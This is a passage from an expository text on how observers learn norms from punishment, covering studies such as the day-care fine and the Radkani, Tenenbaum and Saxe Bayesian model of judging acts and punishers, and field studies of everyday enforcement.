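### What a sanction reveals about everyone else

The non-sharers' reasoning was sound, since companies don't sue thousands of people over something rare. A sanction can therefore teach observers that a behaviour is disapproved of (an injunctive norm) while weakening their belief that most people avoid it (a descriptive norm).

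Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Sanctions that signal*, looked for this effect in conduct using a minimum-effort game. In this game, the lowest effort anyone makes limits what the whole group achieves, much as a dinner cannot start until the last guest arrives. High effort is worthwhile only if everyone else makes it too, so players who want to cooperate need to know what the others are likely to do.

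The experimenter introduced sanctions in some groups, while in others a participant who knew more about the players' earlier effort chose whether to introduce them. Cooperative players took a sanction chosen by the participant as a bad sign, and it improved their behaviour significantly less than one introduced by the experimenter.

Sanctions gave players an incentive in both kinds of group, but players could learn about the others only from the choice to introduce sanctions. The comparison therefore separates what players learned from what they stood to lose, which is normally hard to do when people face the sanctions themselves.

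The players learned a fact about other people's behaviour rather than a norm. Galbiati and colleagues chose a coordination game so that beliefs and information would matter most. In such a game, even a generous person has no reason to make an effort that will be wasted because someone else is lazy. But a person who thinks littering is wrong can keep using the bin however many others don't, so learning from a sanction that others break a rule might do less damage to the rule when people hold it for moral reasons.

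### The day-care fine

The best-known example of a sanction that went wrong comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied Israeli day-care centres where parents had signed a contract to collect their children on time, but the contract set no penalty for lateness. After counting late parents for four weeks, they introduced a fine at some of the centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (then about $2.72) per child.

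Lateness at those centres rose steadily. According to Bregant and colleagues, it had nearly doubled after 12 weeks, and it stayed at the higher level when the experimenters removed the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the fine changed what lateness meant, from breaking an obligation to be on time to buying extra child care at a good price. That would also explain why the lateness continued after the fine ended, if parents who had come to see the extra time as a service did not go back to seeing it as an imposition.

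These figures could have other explanations. The contract didn't say what would happen if parents were often late, and some may have feared losing their place. The fine showed them that the penalty was 10 shekels. It may also have told punctual parents that many others came late, much as a chosen sanction did in the experiment by Galbiati and colleagues. Counting late parents isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

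These parents faced the fine themselves, rather than only seeing others fined. That usually makes it harder to show that a sanction taught people anything, since they can respond to a cost without changing their minds about the act. Here, though, the cost should have made parents more punctual, and they became less so. Whatever they concluded from the fine must therefore have outweighed the money. The study doesn't show whether a parent at another centre would have drawn the same conclusion from hearing about it.

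If people can see a fine as either a punishment or a price, the way an authority explains it should affect how they respond. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca told students that they would lose their £2 payment for taking part in an experiment if they came more than 15 minutes late. Of those who read that latecomers caused large inconveniences and would lose the money "for this reason", 80% came on time. Of those who read that the money would compensate the project for its costs, only 60% did. In a second study, people saw lateness as more of a moral transgression when the wording presented the fine as a punishment.

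The first wording also called the inconvenience "large", so students who read it may have been more punctual because they thought lateness did more harm. Mulder and van Dijk avoided this problem in a public library, where borrowers read either that fines for late books discouraged people from keeping them longer or that the fines paid for the extra borrowing time. Borrowers with late books felt guiltier than punctual ones only if they had read that the fine was meant to discourage lateness.

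A small fine does not always lead people to treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid, however. Bregant and colleagues describe Patricia Funk's study of Swiss cantons where voting had long been compulsory and the fine for not voting was usually a dollar or less. When five cantons repealed these laws, turnout fell by six to ten per cent. Hardly anyone would vote just to avoid so small a fine, and Funk's explanation is that citizens had learned from the law itself that they ought to vote.

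The two fines were similar in size, and the people concerned faced both themselves. The Swiss fine was part of a law that already described voting as a duty, while the day-care fine was introduced on its own and was the first information parents had about the consequences of being late. This difference might explain the opposite results, although voting in a national election and collecting a child from day care differ in many other ways.

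### Disapproval without a threat

Ideally, researchers testing whether sanctions change conduct through what people infer would remove the threat altogether. In a 2008 study, Mulder had people decide whether to keep money or give it to their group. She told some that punishments for not contributing were common in such games, and others that rewards for contributing were common, but nobody was going to receive either.

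People who had heard about punishments gave more and expressed more moral concern about the decision. In a second study, people judged a selfish player more strictly when the situation carried a punishment for selfishness than when it carried a reward for cooperation.

Mulder thinks that punishment makes a behaviour seem obligatory, while reward makes it seem optional. The participants were only told about a sanction, so they could not avoid a loss or earn a bonus by giving more. The result is therefore better evidence of inference than the day-care study or the Swiss one. It does not show whether news of punishment made people more generous or news of rewards made them less so. The participants may also have taken the announcement as a hint about what the experimenter wanted.

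Blanchard and colleagues' experiments on racism are closer to the scene at the temple because the participants heard a person express disapproval. After hearing someone condemn racism, they stated stronger anti-racist opinions. They had done nothing to deserve a sanction and did not face one.

Most participants must already have known that many people consider racism wrong. They probably learned from the other person how people in that place felt about it, or how openly one could say so. It also matters whether participants answered aloud or in private. Somebody who has just heard a stranger denounce racism might agree with him out of conviction, or might only want to avoid an argument. Either way the remark has had an effect, and a community where people don't feel free to voice racist opinions differs from one where they do. But only a change that lasts after the stranger has gone would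 suggest that the listener had accepted the norm as her own.

### Learning to punish from someone else

Adults, like the children who copied a punishing model, can learn from others how readily to punish. In *Learning moral values* (FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps, 2018), participants received unfair splits of money from another player. On their own, they strongly preferred to make up their losses and seldom punished the other player. After learning that someone else wanted to punish such unfairness, they punished it more themselves, both in the laboratory and online.

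After observing an enforcer's wishes, the participants changed their views on how one should respond to unfair splits. They already considered these splits unfair, so they had no new prohibition to learn.

A few other people's opinions can have a similar effect. In the Brown University press release *Individuals are swayed by their peers, leading to more severe punishments* (2019), Oriel FeldmanHall describes five experiments with almost 400 participants. Most of the experiments involved selfish behaviour in games played for money. According to the release, exposure to a few others' preferences was enough to increase recommended punishments by 40%. Part of the reason could be emotional. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (Konishi, Oe and colleagues, 2017) links stronger punitive feelings to the belief that others also condemn the act.

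The findings so far concern acts that people were already inclined to resent. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, a follow-up to the 2018 study, used the ultimatum game for a harder test of whether people can learn to punish unfairness that benefits them. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of 10 cents out of a dollar, but they rarely reject offers of 90 cents.

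1. Each participant first responded to a range of offers on her own behalf, from 10 cents to 90.
2. She then made the same kind of decision for another person, the "Teacher". After each one she learned whether the Teacher would have accepted or rejected the offer.
3. Finally, she responded to offers on her own behalf again.

In the first experiment, 100 participants had a Teacher who usually rejected only the offers that left the Teacher with less. Another 100 had a Teacher who usually rejected any unequal offer, including generous ones. Afterwards, the second group was more likely to reject generous offers made to them. The change in rejection rates differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for offers of 70 cents and 15 points for offers of 90 cents.

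These participants seem to have learned something more general than a habit of rejecting particular offers, such as 90 cents. They also rated the generous offers as less fair, by about one point more than the other group did. And a model in which participants worked out how much the Teacher disliked each kind of inequality fitted their choices better than one in which they learned a separate response to each offer. The Teacher's dislike of inequality is still one person's preference, however, and not necessarily a shared norm.

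*eLife*, which published the study, rates the evidence as incomplete. Its reviewers question whether people learned to value equality, since the groups would also differ if those who saw a more selfish Teacher simply felt less guilty over time about taking the larger share. The first experiment provides some evidence against this explanation, because rejections of generous offers changed noticeably only in the group whose Teacher rejected them.

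These participants also had training that a bystander at a single scolding does not get. They made decisions for the Teacher, found out when they were wrong, and practised the right answer many times. To test how much a bystander would learn, the experimenters could have another group watch someone else make the Teacher's decisions, then judge a new kind of unfairness with a different partner.

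## A model of how observers judge the act and the punisher together

The same severe penalty can lead people to different conclusions, as it did with students who trusted or distrusted their university and with file sharers and non-sharers. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), cognitive scientists who published a fuller version of the 2023 model, offer one explanation. They argue that people who see a punishment work out how wrong the act was and what the punisher wanted at the same time, and that each judgment depends on the other.

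The model uses inverse planning, working back from a person's choice to the beliefs and motives that best explain it. According to *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), the observer does this by imagining how someone with each possible goal would plan. The better an action serves a goal, the more likely a person with that goal is to choose it. Someone who sees a neighbour leave the house with a towel and goggles infers that the neighbour is going to the pool, because few other goals would lead someone to pack both.

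### What the enforcer weighs

In Radkani and colleagues' model, an observer imagines how an authority decides what to do after catching somebody doing something. An authority is anyone in a position to punish, from a parent to the head of a university. The authority chooses a response, *p*, which may be a harsh punishment, a mild one or nothing at all. She considers three consequences of each response.

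- U_self(p) is the cost or benefit to herself. The old woman at the temple risks a quarrel if she shouts at the visitor, but gains if she can collect a fee from him.
- U_target(p) is the harm to the person she punishes. It is zero if she does nothing and becomes more negative as the punishment gets more severe.
- U_justice(p) is how well the response fits the wrong. It is highest for a proportional response and lower for one that is too lenient or too harsh.

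Authorities differ in how much they care about each consequence. The model gives each one a weight, written α, and adds the results:

```
U_total(p) = α_target · U_target(p)
           + α₀ · α_justice · U_justice(p)
           + α₁ · α_self · U_self(p)
```

The weights represent the authority's motives. A more selfish authority has a higher α_self, and one who cares more about proportionality has a higher α_justice. Both run from 0 to 1. The weight α_target measures bias and runs from −0.5 to 0.5. An authority with a negative value wants to hurt the target, one with a positive value wants to protect him, and an impartial one has a value near zero. The constants α₀ and α₁ set how much justice and self-interest count relative to harm to the target, and they are the same for every authority.

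Proportionality needs a formula of its own:

```
harshness(p) = η_w · wrongness − η_t · U_target(p) + h₀

U_justice(p) = harshness(p)         if harshness(p) ≤ 0
U_justice(p) = −γ · harshness(p)    if harshness(p) > 0
```

Harshness is zero when the punishment fits the act, negative when it is too lenient and positive when it is too harsh. U_justice is therefore zero for a perfect fit and negative otherwise. The constant γ sets how much excessive harshness counts compared with excessive leniency. Two other constants set how harsh a response seems: η_t is the effect of how much it hurts the target, and η_w is the effect of how wrong the act was. For the formula to work as intended, η_w has to be negative, since the same fine seems less harsh when the offence is worse. The constant h₀ is the starting level of harshness. The researchers estimated η_w and η_t from participants' own ratings of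 how lenient or harsh various responses were.

The authority usually picks the response with the highest total, but not always. A softmax rule, a standard way of turning values into probabilities, expresses this:

```
P(p | wrongness, α, U) ∝ exp(β · U_total(p))
```

Here α stands for all three motives and U for the consequences to the authority and the target. The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each response is its exp(β · U_total) divided by the sum of exp(β · U_total) over all possible responses. The number β sets how consistently the authority picks the best response. If punishing beats doing nothing by one unit and β is 2.2, an authority with only those two options punishes nine times out of ten. If β is zero, she punishes half the time.

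### Working backwards

The observer sees only *p*. To get from there to the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives, she uses Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

```
P(wrongness, α | p, U) ∝ P(p | wrongness, α, U) × P(wrongness, α)
```

The last term, her prior belief, is how plausible she found each combination of wrongness and motives before she saw what the authority did. The middle term comes from the softmax rule and is the probability that an authority with those motives would respond this way to an act that wrong. Multiplying them gives her new belief about each combination.

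An authority who cares about justice punishes serious wrongs more severely than trivial ones, so an observer can learn something about the act from her choice. The observer learns little if the authority doesn't care about justice, because she would then respond in much the same way whatever the act was.

The more confident the observer is in a belief, the less that belief changes. The model represents each belief as a spread of possible values, which is narrower when she is more confident. If she is sure about the act and unsure about the authority, a surprising punishment mostly changes her opinion of the authority.

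### An illustration with numbers

This example is simplified, and its numbers are invented. There are only two kinds of enforcer. A just enforcer punishes wrong acts with probability 0.9 and harmless acts with probability 0.1. An indifferent enforcer punishes both kinds of act with probability 0.5. The traveller thinks stepping on the temple sill is as likely to be wrong as harmless, and she is 80% sure that the old woman is a just enforcer. The old woman then punishes a visitor for stepping on it.

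| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of punishing | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong act, just enforcer | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Wrong act, indifferent enforcer | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmless act, just enforcer | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Harmless act, indifferent enforcer | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. The traveller now thinks the act is 82% likely to be wrong (0.72 + 0.10). If she had been only 20% sure that the old woman was just, the same calculation would have given 58%.

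Her opinion of the old woman hasn't changed, since 0.72 and 0.08 add up to 0.80. But if she had known from the start that stepping on the sill was harmless, only the bottom two rows would apply, and her belief that the old woman is just would fall from 0.80 to 0.44 (0.08 out of 0.18).

### The three experiments

Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three preregistered experiments with 1,254 US adults recruited online. Each participant read six stories set in imaginary societies. In each story, an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing" (a nonsense word here, unrelated to the block game), and can respond in one of three ways, such as taking away all, half or none of the person's "jats".

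Participants first rated how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, how biased the authority was for or against the person, and how selfish the authority was. They then rated all four again for each of the three possible responses. Repeating the ratings shows how much each participant's beliefs changed, but it may also have led participants to think their answers should differ.

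| Study | Participants | What the stories varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 358 | How wrong the act was, or whether the authority cared about justice, or neither |
| 2 | 535 | Whether the authority was the person's ally, competitor or neither |
| 3 | 361 | Whether punishing cost the authority something, benefited the authority or did neither |

Studies 2 and 3 also gave some participants information about the act, and study 2 gave some information about the authority's concern for justice.

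The table shows the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between study 1 participants' ratings when the authority punished and when the authority did nothing. Figures marked "about" combine the published effect for one condition with the published difference between conditions.

| Rating | What participants had read | Difference if the authority punished |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | The authority cares about justice | +1.28 |
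| Wrongness of the act | The authority doesn't particularly care about justice | about +0.70 |
| Wrongness of the act | The act is not wrong | about +0.28 |
| Authority's concern for justice | The act is wrong | +2.22 |
| Authority's concern for justice | The act is somewhat wrong | about +0.99 |
| Authority's concern for justice | The act is not wrong | about −1.48 |

As the model predicts, participants learned most about the act when they trusted the authority and had no firm opinion of the act. The authority looked much more just after punishing a wrong act and less just after punishing a harmless one. Participants also thought the authority was more biased against the person punished when the act was harmless than when it was wrong.

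When participants had read only that the authority cared about justice, they judged the act 0.61 points more wrong after a harsh punishment than after a mild one. For a somewhat wrong act, harsh punishment made the authority look no more just than mild punishment did.

When the authority didn't particularly care about justice, participants still rated punished acts about 0.7 points more wrong, a little over half the effect for a just authority. Radkani and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that punishment by such an authority "failed to communicate wrongness". The model predicts a smaller effect in this case rather than none, because observers can't be certain that the authority never punishes for good reasons. In the 2023 study, Radkani and Saxe found that people more often answered "I don't know" about the act when they had read that the authority was not motivated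 by justice. The average ratings don't show this, because the researchers scored those answers at the middle of the scale.

#### Friends, rivals and profit

People expect an authority to go easy on an ally and be hard on a competitor. In study 2, participants learned more about the act when the authority did the opposite, by punishing an ally or letting a competitor off. For example, a manager who reprimands her closest friend for leaving early gives her staff better evidence of a rule than one who reprimands a rival. The effect was small, at 0.27 points among participants with no other information and 0.18 among those who had read that the authority cared about justice. The second figure fell just short of statistical significance.

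In study 3, authorities looked less selfish when their choice went against their own interests, and more selfish when it was unjust. They also looked more just when they gave something up. But people thought the act was equally wrong whether the authority gained or lost from punishing it. This is a weak test, because participants had already read whether the act was wrong and had little reason to change their minds. To find out whether people learn less from a punishment when the authority profits from it, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with acts people are unsure about.

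Games with real money suggest that people respond differently to punishers who profit from punishing. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, had players choose between keeping $20 and splitting it equally with another person. A third player could then take money from them. Among 950 participants, those who knew that the third player would earn a bonus for punishing shared less often than those who faced no punisher, while an unpaid punisher made no difference to sharing.

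In a repeated version of the game, sharing fell in the first round with paid punishers, before they had taken anything from anyone. In another experiment, a computer program always punished players who kept the money and never punished those who shared. Players who believed the punisher was earning a bonus still shared less than the others, and the gap did not close over eight rounds.

Alam and Rai conclude that paying punishers makes punishment a less clear signal of their motives and of the norm. But the players may simply have feared losing money even if they shared. This was reasonable, since in the repeated game paid punishers took money from 23% of players who shared, and unpaid punishers from 8%. When the researchers told players that only those who kept everything could lose money, sharing increased, especially when the punisher was paid. Either way, the players considered what the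 punisher wanted. These results don't show that the players changed their minds about whether people ought to share. The players also faced the punishment themselves.

### How well the model predicted the answers

To test the model, Radkani and colleagues set its constants using five of the six stories in study 1 and predicted participants' answers for the sixth. They did this six times, leaving out a different story each time. They then used the constants from study 1 to predict the results of studies 2 and 3, which had new participants and new circumstances.

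They compared the model with simpler ones that predict each change in belief directly from how much the punishment hurts the target, or from that and how much it hurts or benefits the authority. A computer program that learns from sanctions but ignores who imposes them has a similar limitation. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual changes in belief, where 1 would be perfect.

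| Change in belief about | Full model, study 1 | Full model, studies 2 and 3 | Harm to target only, studies 2 and 3 | Harm to target and consequences for authority, studies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Authority's bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

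The full model did better than the simpler models on every belief, even though they had a separate formula for each one. Its weakest result was for selfishness in study 1, where the authority had nothing to gain or lose by punishing. That result improved once the stories included gains and losses.

The correlation for wrongness in study 1 was 0.99 for participants' beliefs after the punishment, rather than the changes in those beliefs. Much of this correlation reflects differences that existed before anyone learned what the authority did. The researchers had told some participants that the act was wrong and others that it was harmless, and they gave the model participants' starting beliefs. All of these correlations are for averages over many participants, so they don't show how well the model predicts what any one person will conclude.

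The simpler models were fairly easy to outperform. The researchers tried adding starting beliefs to them, but each formula got only the starting belief about the thing it predicted. The formula for the authority's concern for justice, for example, still had no information about how wrong participants thought the act was. The comparison is good evidence that people's opinions of the act and the punisher affect each other, but weaker evidence that people form those opinions by anything like Bayes' rule. A list of rules of thumb, such as "someone who punishes a harmless act is unfair", might predict their judgments nearly as well.

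The model failed to predict that people would see an authority as more just simply for acting against her own interests, or as more selfish simply for being unjust. It treats selfishness and concern for justice as separate motives, but participants seem to have connected them more directly. Perhaps people who think badly of an authority in one respect tend to think badly of her in others.

### What people learn when nobody punishes

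In the model, doing nothing is also a choice, so an observer can learn from it. In the illustration, the old woman could have watched the visitor step on the sill and said nothing. The traveller's belief that the act was wrong would then have fallen from 0.50 to 0.18 if she was 80% sure that the old woman was just, but only to 0.42 if she was 20% sure. If the traveller had already known that the act was wrong, the silence would have lowered her belief that the old woman was just from 0.80 to 0.44.

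In Radkani and Saxe's 2023 study, people changed their opinion of the authority most when the authority did nothing about a very harmful act. Punishing the act, mildly or harshly, changed their opinion much less. People tended to assume from the start that authorities care about justice, so punishing a serious wrong only confirmed what they expected. Participants in the 2025 study also took inaction over a wrong act as a sign that the authority favoured the person who did it.

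Bystanders may lose more trust than victims when they leave unfairness unpunished. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, asked people whom they would prefer as a partner in a game that depends on trust. The preference for someone who had accepted an unfair offer was 73% when that person was the victim, but 45% when they had accepted it on someone else's behalf. Letting an offence go may seem forgiving in a victim but uncaring in a bystander.

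For a minor offence, though, doing nothing can look best. In *Not all punishment is equal*, 68 children aged five to ten heard about someone who could take items away from a child who had shared unfairly. Children across this age range judged taking nothing most favourably. This fits the model if they think unfair sharing is too minor to deserve a penalty.

In Radkani and colleagues' stories, the authority has always caught the person and could have punished them. In daily life, the old woman may have been looking the other way, or the visitor may have been too important to scold. In either case, an observer can learn little about the sill from her silence. The researchers suggest adding the authority's power to punish to future versions of the model. An observer would also have to judge whether the authority noticed the act.

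### How one punishment can teach opposite lessons

Suppose two visitors at the temple are undecided about whether the old woman is just. One is 90% sure that stepping on the sill is wrong, and the other is 90% sure that it is harmless. With the probabilities from the illustration, her shout raises the first visitor's belief that she is just from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowers the second's to 0.26. Both reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs, and they now disagree about the woman as well as the sill.

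Both visitors' belief that the act is wrong, however, has risen, the first's from 0.90 to 0.95 and the second's from 0.10 to 0.21.

Radkani and colleagues tested this kind of disagreement in a fourth experiment. Participants read that, on four days in a row, an authority harshly punished people for daxing. Some participants started out believing that daxing was wrong, some that it was harmless, and some knew nothing about it but believed that the authority was just. Each group had between 52 and 57 people. The table shows how far apart pairs of groups were after the fourth punishment.

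| Groups | Gap in how wrong they thought the act was | Gap in how just they thought the authority was |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the act wrong / trusted the authority | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Thought the act wrong / thought it harmless | 2.00 | 1.66 |

People who thought daxing was wrong came to trust the authority, and people who trusted the authority came to think daxing was wrong, so these two groups ended up agreeing. The groups who disagreed about daxing still disagreed after four punishments, and by then they also disagreed about the authority. Punishing more people is therefore a poor way to persuade those who are sure the act is harmless.

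Punishment never made participants think the act was more acceptable. The model does not easily explain people like the file sharers, who judged an act less unethical after learning of a severe sanction. Radkani and colleagues say the model would predict such a backlash only if observers believed that the authority benefits from suppressing acts that are right. Some file sharers may well have believed that about the record companies, but the experiments gave participants no reason to believe it about the authority in the story.

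Participants who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures deference to authority and the wish to punish rule-breakers, started out thinking the authority more just and the act more wrong. These differences remained after participants learned of a harsh punishment. They persisted or grew in simulations of four further punishments, but the researchers did not test this with real people.

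*The Limits of Legitimacy*, a preprint describing four experiments, supports one part of the model more than the other. People who agreed morally with what an offender had done saw the punisher as less legitimate, as the model predicts. But the punisher's legitimacy had only mixed effects on how they judged the act. These mixed effects may still fit the model, because a trusted punisher should have little influence on people who already have firm views. They suggest that legitimacy may matter less for familiar offences than it did for daxing.

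### Punishing to make an impression

If observers judge punishers, people have a reason to consider how they will be judged before they punish. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*, let participants pay to punish someone who had divided money unfairly. Participants punished more often and more harshly when watched by someone who would later decide how much money to trust them with.

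Helping is a clearer way to earn trust. In the same study, being watched increased helping more than punishing, and people preferred helpers as partners more strongly than they preferred punishers. Heffner and FeldmanHall likewise found that 82% preferred a third party who compensated the victim. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports that people do not trust punishers more for acting without weighing the cost. Rushing to help is probably a sign of generosity, but someone who rushes to punish may just enjoy hurting people.

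Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, had already built this into a model of the punisher. It adds one term to what the punisher weighs:

```
U_communicative(a) = U_base(a) + α_reputation · U_reputation(a)
```

Here *a* is the action, and U_base is the value of its direct consequences for the punisher, the target and society. U_reputation is the probability that the audience will form the impression the punisher wants. She estimates it by imagining the audience's inverse planning. The weight α_reputation measures how much she cares about that audience.

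The model predicts that people who want to seem unselfish should be more willing to punish when it costs them more, and less willing when they are paid for it. The researchers found no experiment that had varied only the cost. But in experiments by Tage Rai, people punished an unfair player less often when they would receive a small payment for it. Other participants imagined punishing a co-worker for insider trading. They were less willing to do it for a small reward than for no reward, but a very large reward restored their willingness.

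The model reproduces these results, but Radkani and colleagues (2022) chose its settings by hand. The model shows that concern for reputation could produce this behaviour, but predicting results in advance would be a stronger test. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends the model to authorities who face an audience with opposing views. Its simulations compare an authority who wants to change people's moral beliefs with one who wants them to think well of her.

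Observers in the 2025 model assume that an authority weighs self-interest, harm and proportionality but never thinks about how she looks to others. Real observers are often more suspicious. If a manager dismisses someone for a minor breach the day before an inspection, employees may suspect that she did it to impress the inspectors, and so learn very little about the rule.

### Who took part, and what they were judging

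The participants in the 2025 experiments were all English-speaking adults in the United States who answered questions online. They read about punishments rather than seeing them, and the researchers measured their opinions but not their behavior.

Some newer work goes beyond adults and invented acts. *The development of punishment*, a conference summary from the Society for Research in Child Development, reports that children learn new norms by observing punishment from legitimate authorities, but gives no figures. Radkani, Qian and Saxe used 50 realistic rules in *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply*. Participants' opinions of the authority affected whether they endorsed a rule and intended to follow it, though they judged stated rules, not punishments.

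The punishers were authorities, so the results may not apply to classmates or strangers. If another traveller shouted at the man on the sill, people might see her as a busybody, or as unusually public-spirited because it wasn't her job. The model could represent either view as a different starting belief, but nobody has measured what people assume about peers who punish.

The stories also tied wrongness closely to harm. In the 2023 version, the wrong act was very rare and seriously harmful, and the act that wasn't wrong was common and harmless. Many conventional norms forbid things that are rare and harmless, such as stepping on a door sill. An observer who thinks only about harm would conclude that the old woman is unfair, when it would be better to infer that the temple has a rule. The model can handle such norms if observers count a breach of custom as a wrong, but the experiments didn't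 test whether they do.

The model also doesn't allow for an authority who is fair but mistaken. It assumes that she knows how wrong the act is and that the observer must work out how much she cares. The observer in the model would therefore treat a new guard who misremembers the temple's rules the same as one who remembers them correctly.

Finally, unlike the traveller at the temple, participants didn't have to work out which act the authority was punishing, because the story stated it. Researchers could test how well people do this by showing them a film of a scolding without saying what it was for, then asking which of several new visitors would also get into trouble.

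## How much enforcement people see in daily life

In most of the experiments so far, an identifiable person sanctioned a single act within seconds. In daily life, people may object days later, complain to someone else, or say nothing. Researchers have studied how people respond in daily life by observing children, asking adults to keep diaries, dropping litter in front of strangers, and taking notes on conversations.

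### What toddlers and preschoolers see and hear

Judith Smetana observed young children in day care for *Toddlers' Social Interactions Regarding Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (1984). When one child hurt another or took a toy, the victim cried, protested or hit back, and adults tended to point out the harm. When a child broke a classroom convention, the response came mostly from adults, who gave orders or reminded the child of the rule.

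A toddler who is watching could therefore learn something about what kind of rule was broken by noticing who reacts. A crying victim is evidence that the act caused harm, while an adult's order with no victim in sight suggests a rule that adults have made or care about. Smetana's observations show that these clues exist, but they don't show whether toddlers use them.

Tone of voice may be another clue. *Mothers' Tone of Voice Depends on the Nature of Infants' Transgressions* (Dahl et al., 2014) found that mothers sounded angrier when infants hurt someone and more fearful when infants put themselves in danger. When infants caused inconvenience, such as a mess, mothers sounded more comforting or playful. Toddlers who were wary of Nina's anger might notice such differences. But the mothers in Dahl's study were speaking to the infant who had misbehaved, and a sibling listening from across the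 room may not know what the infant did.

Preschoolers also tell adults about other children's misdeeds. In *Children's Tattling* (2010), Gordon Ingram and Jesse Bering report that when children in two Belfast preschools told an adult what another child had done, they were usually reporting a broken rule, and usually truthfully. Anyone within earshot hears the accusation and the teacher's response, but the response can be hard to interpret. If the teacher shrugs, a listener could conclude that the act is allowed, that the teacher is busy, or that children shouldn't tattle.

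### Two weeks of other people's wrongdoing

*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) followed 257 adults in the Netherlands for two weeks. At seven each evening, participants received a text message asking whether anyone had wronged them that day, and whether they had witnessed or heard about a wrong done to someone else. They reported at least one violation in 43% of the 2,888 surveys they completed, for a total of 1,468 violations.

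Participants then said whether they had confronted the offender, told someone else in the offender's absence, or avoided the offender. A week or two later, the researchers asked what participants had done since.

| Response | Same day | Same day, if the participant had been present | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told someone else | 44.1% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Confronted the offender | 35.4% | 42.6% | 24.9% |
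| Avoided the offender | 34.8% | 37.4% | 27.9% |

A participant could do all three, so the percentages overlap and don't show how often people did nothing. At least 44% of cases drew some response on the same day, so at most 56% drew none.

Only one of these responses is easy for a bystander to see. If a man stops having lunch with a colleague who lied to him, the rest of the office may not notice for weeks, and may then assume he had some unrelated reason. Gossip informs only the people who hear it.

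The confrontations people see are also unrepresentative. Molho and colleagues found that people confronted offenders more often when they were the victims themselves, when they had more power in the situation, and when they valued the offender. Confrontation was much rarer when a stranger wronged another stranger. Observers therefore mostly see victims and powerful people object, and seldom see the more informative reaction of an unharmed bystander.

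The more wrong participants thought an act was, the more likely they were to gossip about the offender or avoid him, and the less likely they were to confront him. An observer who judged acts by how often people get told off for them would tend to underestimate how wrong the serious ones are. The effect on confrontation was small, however, and these were everyday offences for which nobody expected the police.

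Disgust was more closely linked to gossip and avoidance than to confrontation, while anger was linked to every response. In Bregant and colleagues' study of imaginary aliens, adults took dislike as a sign that an act was disgusting. That inference is reasonable if people often shun those who disgust them, and the link between disgust and avoidance gives it some support.

Diaries also have limitations. Participants decided for themselves what counted as wrong and described their own responses, and some may have remembered a sigh as a confrontation. Molho and colleagues also acknowledge that two weeks of questions may have made participants more alert to violations and readier to intervene.

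### Litter on a station platform

Researchers can stage a violation to observe how people respond without relying on their accounts of themselves. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) had women drop either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish beside lone passengers at Cologne's two largest stations. A colleague standing a few metres away noted whether the passenger objected or asked the woman to pick up the litter.

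In half of the 404 trials, the woman then "accidentally" dropped some books, so that the passenger could also punish her by not helping.

| What she dropped | Passengers who objected, no books | Passengers who objected, books dropped | Passengers who helped with the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee cup | 18.6% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Bag of rubbish | 21.0% | 7.8% | 11.8% |

About one passenger in five objected when there were no books. At that rate, someone who saw five people drop litter would have a one in three chance of seeing no one object. The size of the offence made no reliable difference, although people surveyed at the same stations thought the bag was worse and deserved a stronger reprimand.

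Most passengers who could have helped the littering woman with her books did not. In an earlier experiment at the same place, 42.9% had helped a woman who had not littered, so the litter was evidently why many passengers withheld help. But nobody watching could have known this from a single case, because a man who doesn't help may be punishing the woman or may have an unrelated reason, such as a bad back.

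Among surveyed passengers who said the litter would bother them but that they wouldn't punish it, 60% gave fear of retaliation as the reason. The figure was 54% for the cup and 67% for the bag, so a worse offence can make people more afraid to object. This fits the diaries, in which people confronted offenders less over worse acts.

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis staged violations of two norms in an Athens underground station for *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012). Only a minority of passengers objected, and they objected considerably less often to violations of the better-known norm. An observer who judged by scoldings alone would have been wrong about which norm was better known.

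These experiments involved strangers who would probably never meet again, among whom one would expect the least enforcement. The Cologne passengers were also standing alone. With other people around, they might have felt braver or waited for someone else to speak.

### Children correcting one another in eight societies

Children are much less reserved when another child breaks the rules of a game. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues studied 376 children aged five to eight in three cities (La Plata, Leipzig and Pune) and five rural communities in Africa and South America.

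1. Each child learned from a video how to sort blocks. Half learned to sort by colour and half by shape, and the speaker in the video presented this as the way to play the game.
2. The child watched another child who had learned the same rule.
3. The child then watched someone who had learned the other rule, without either of them knowing this.

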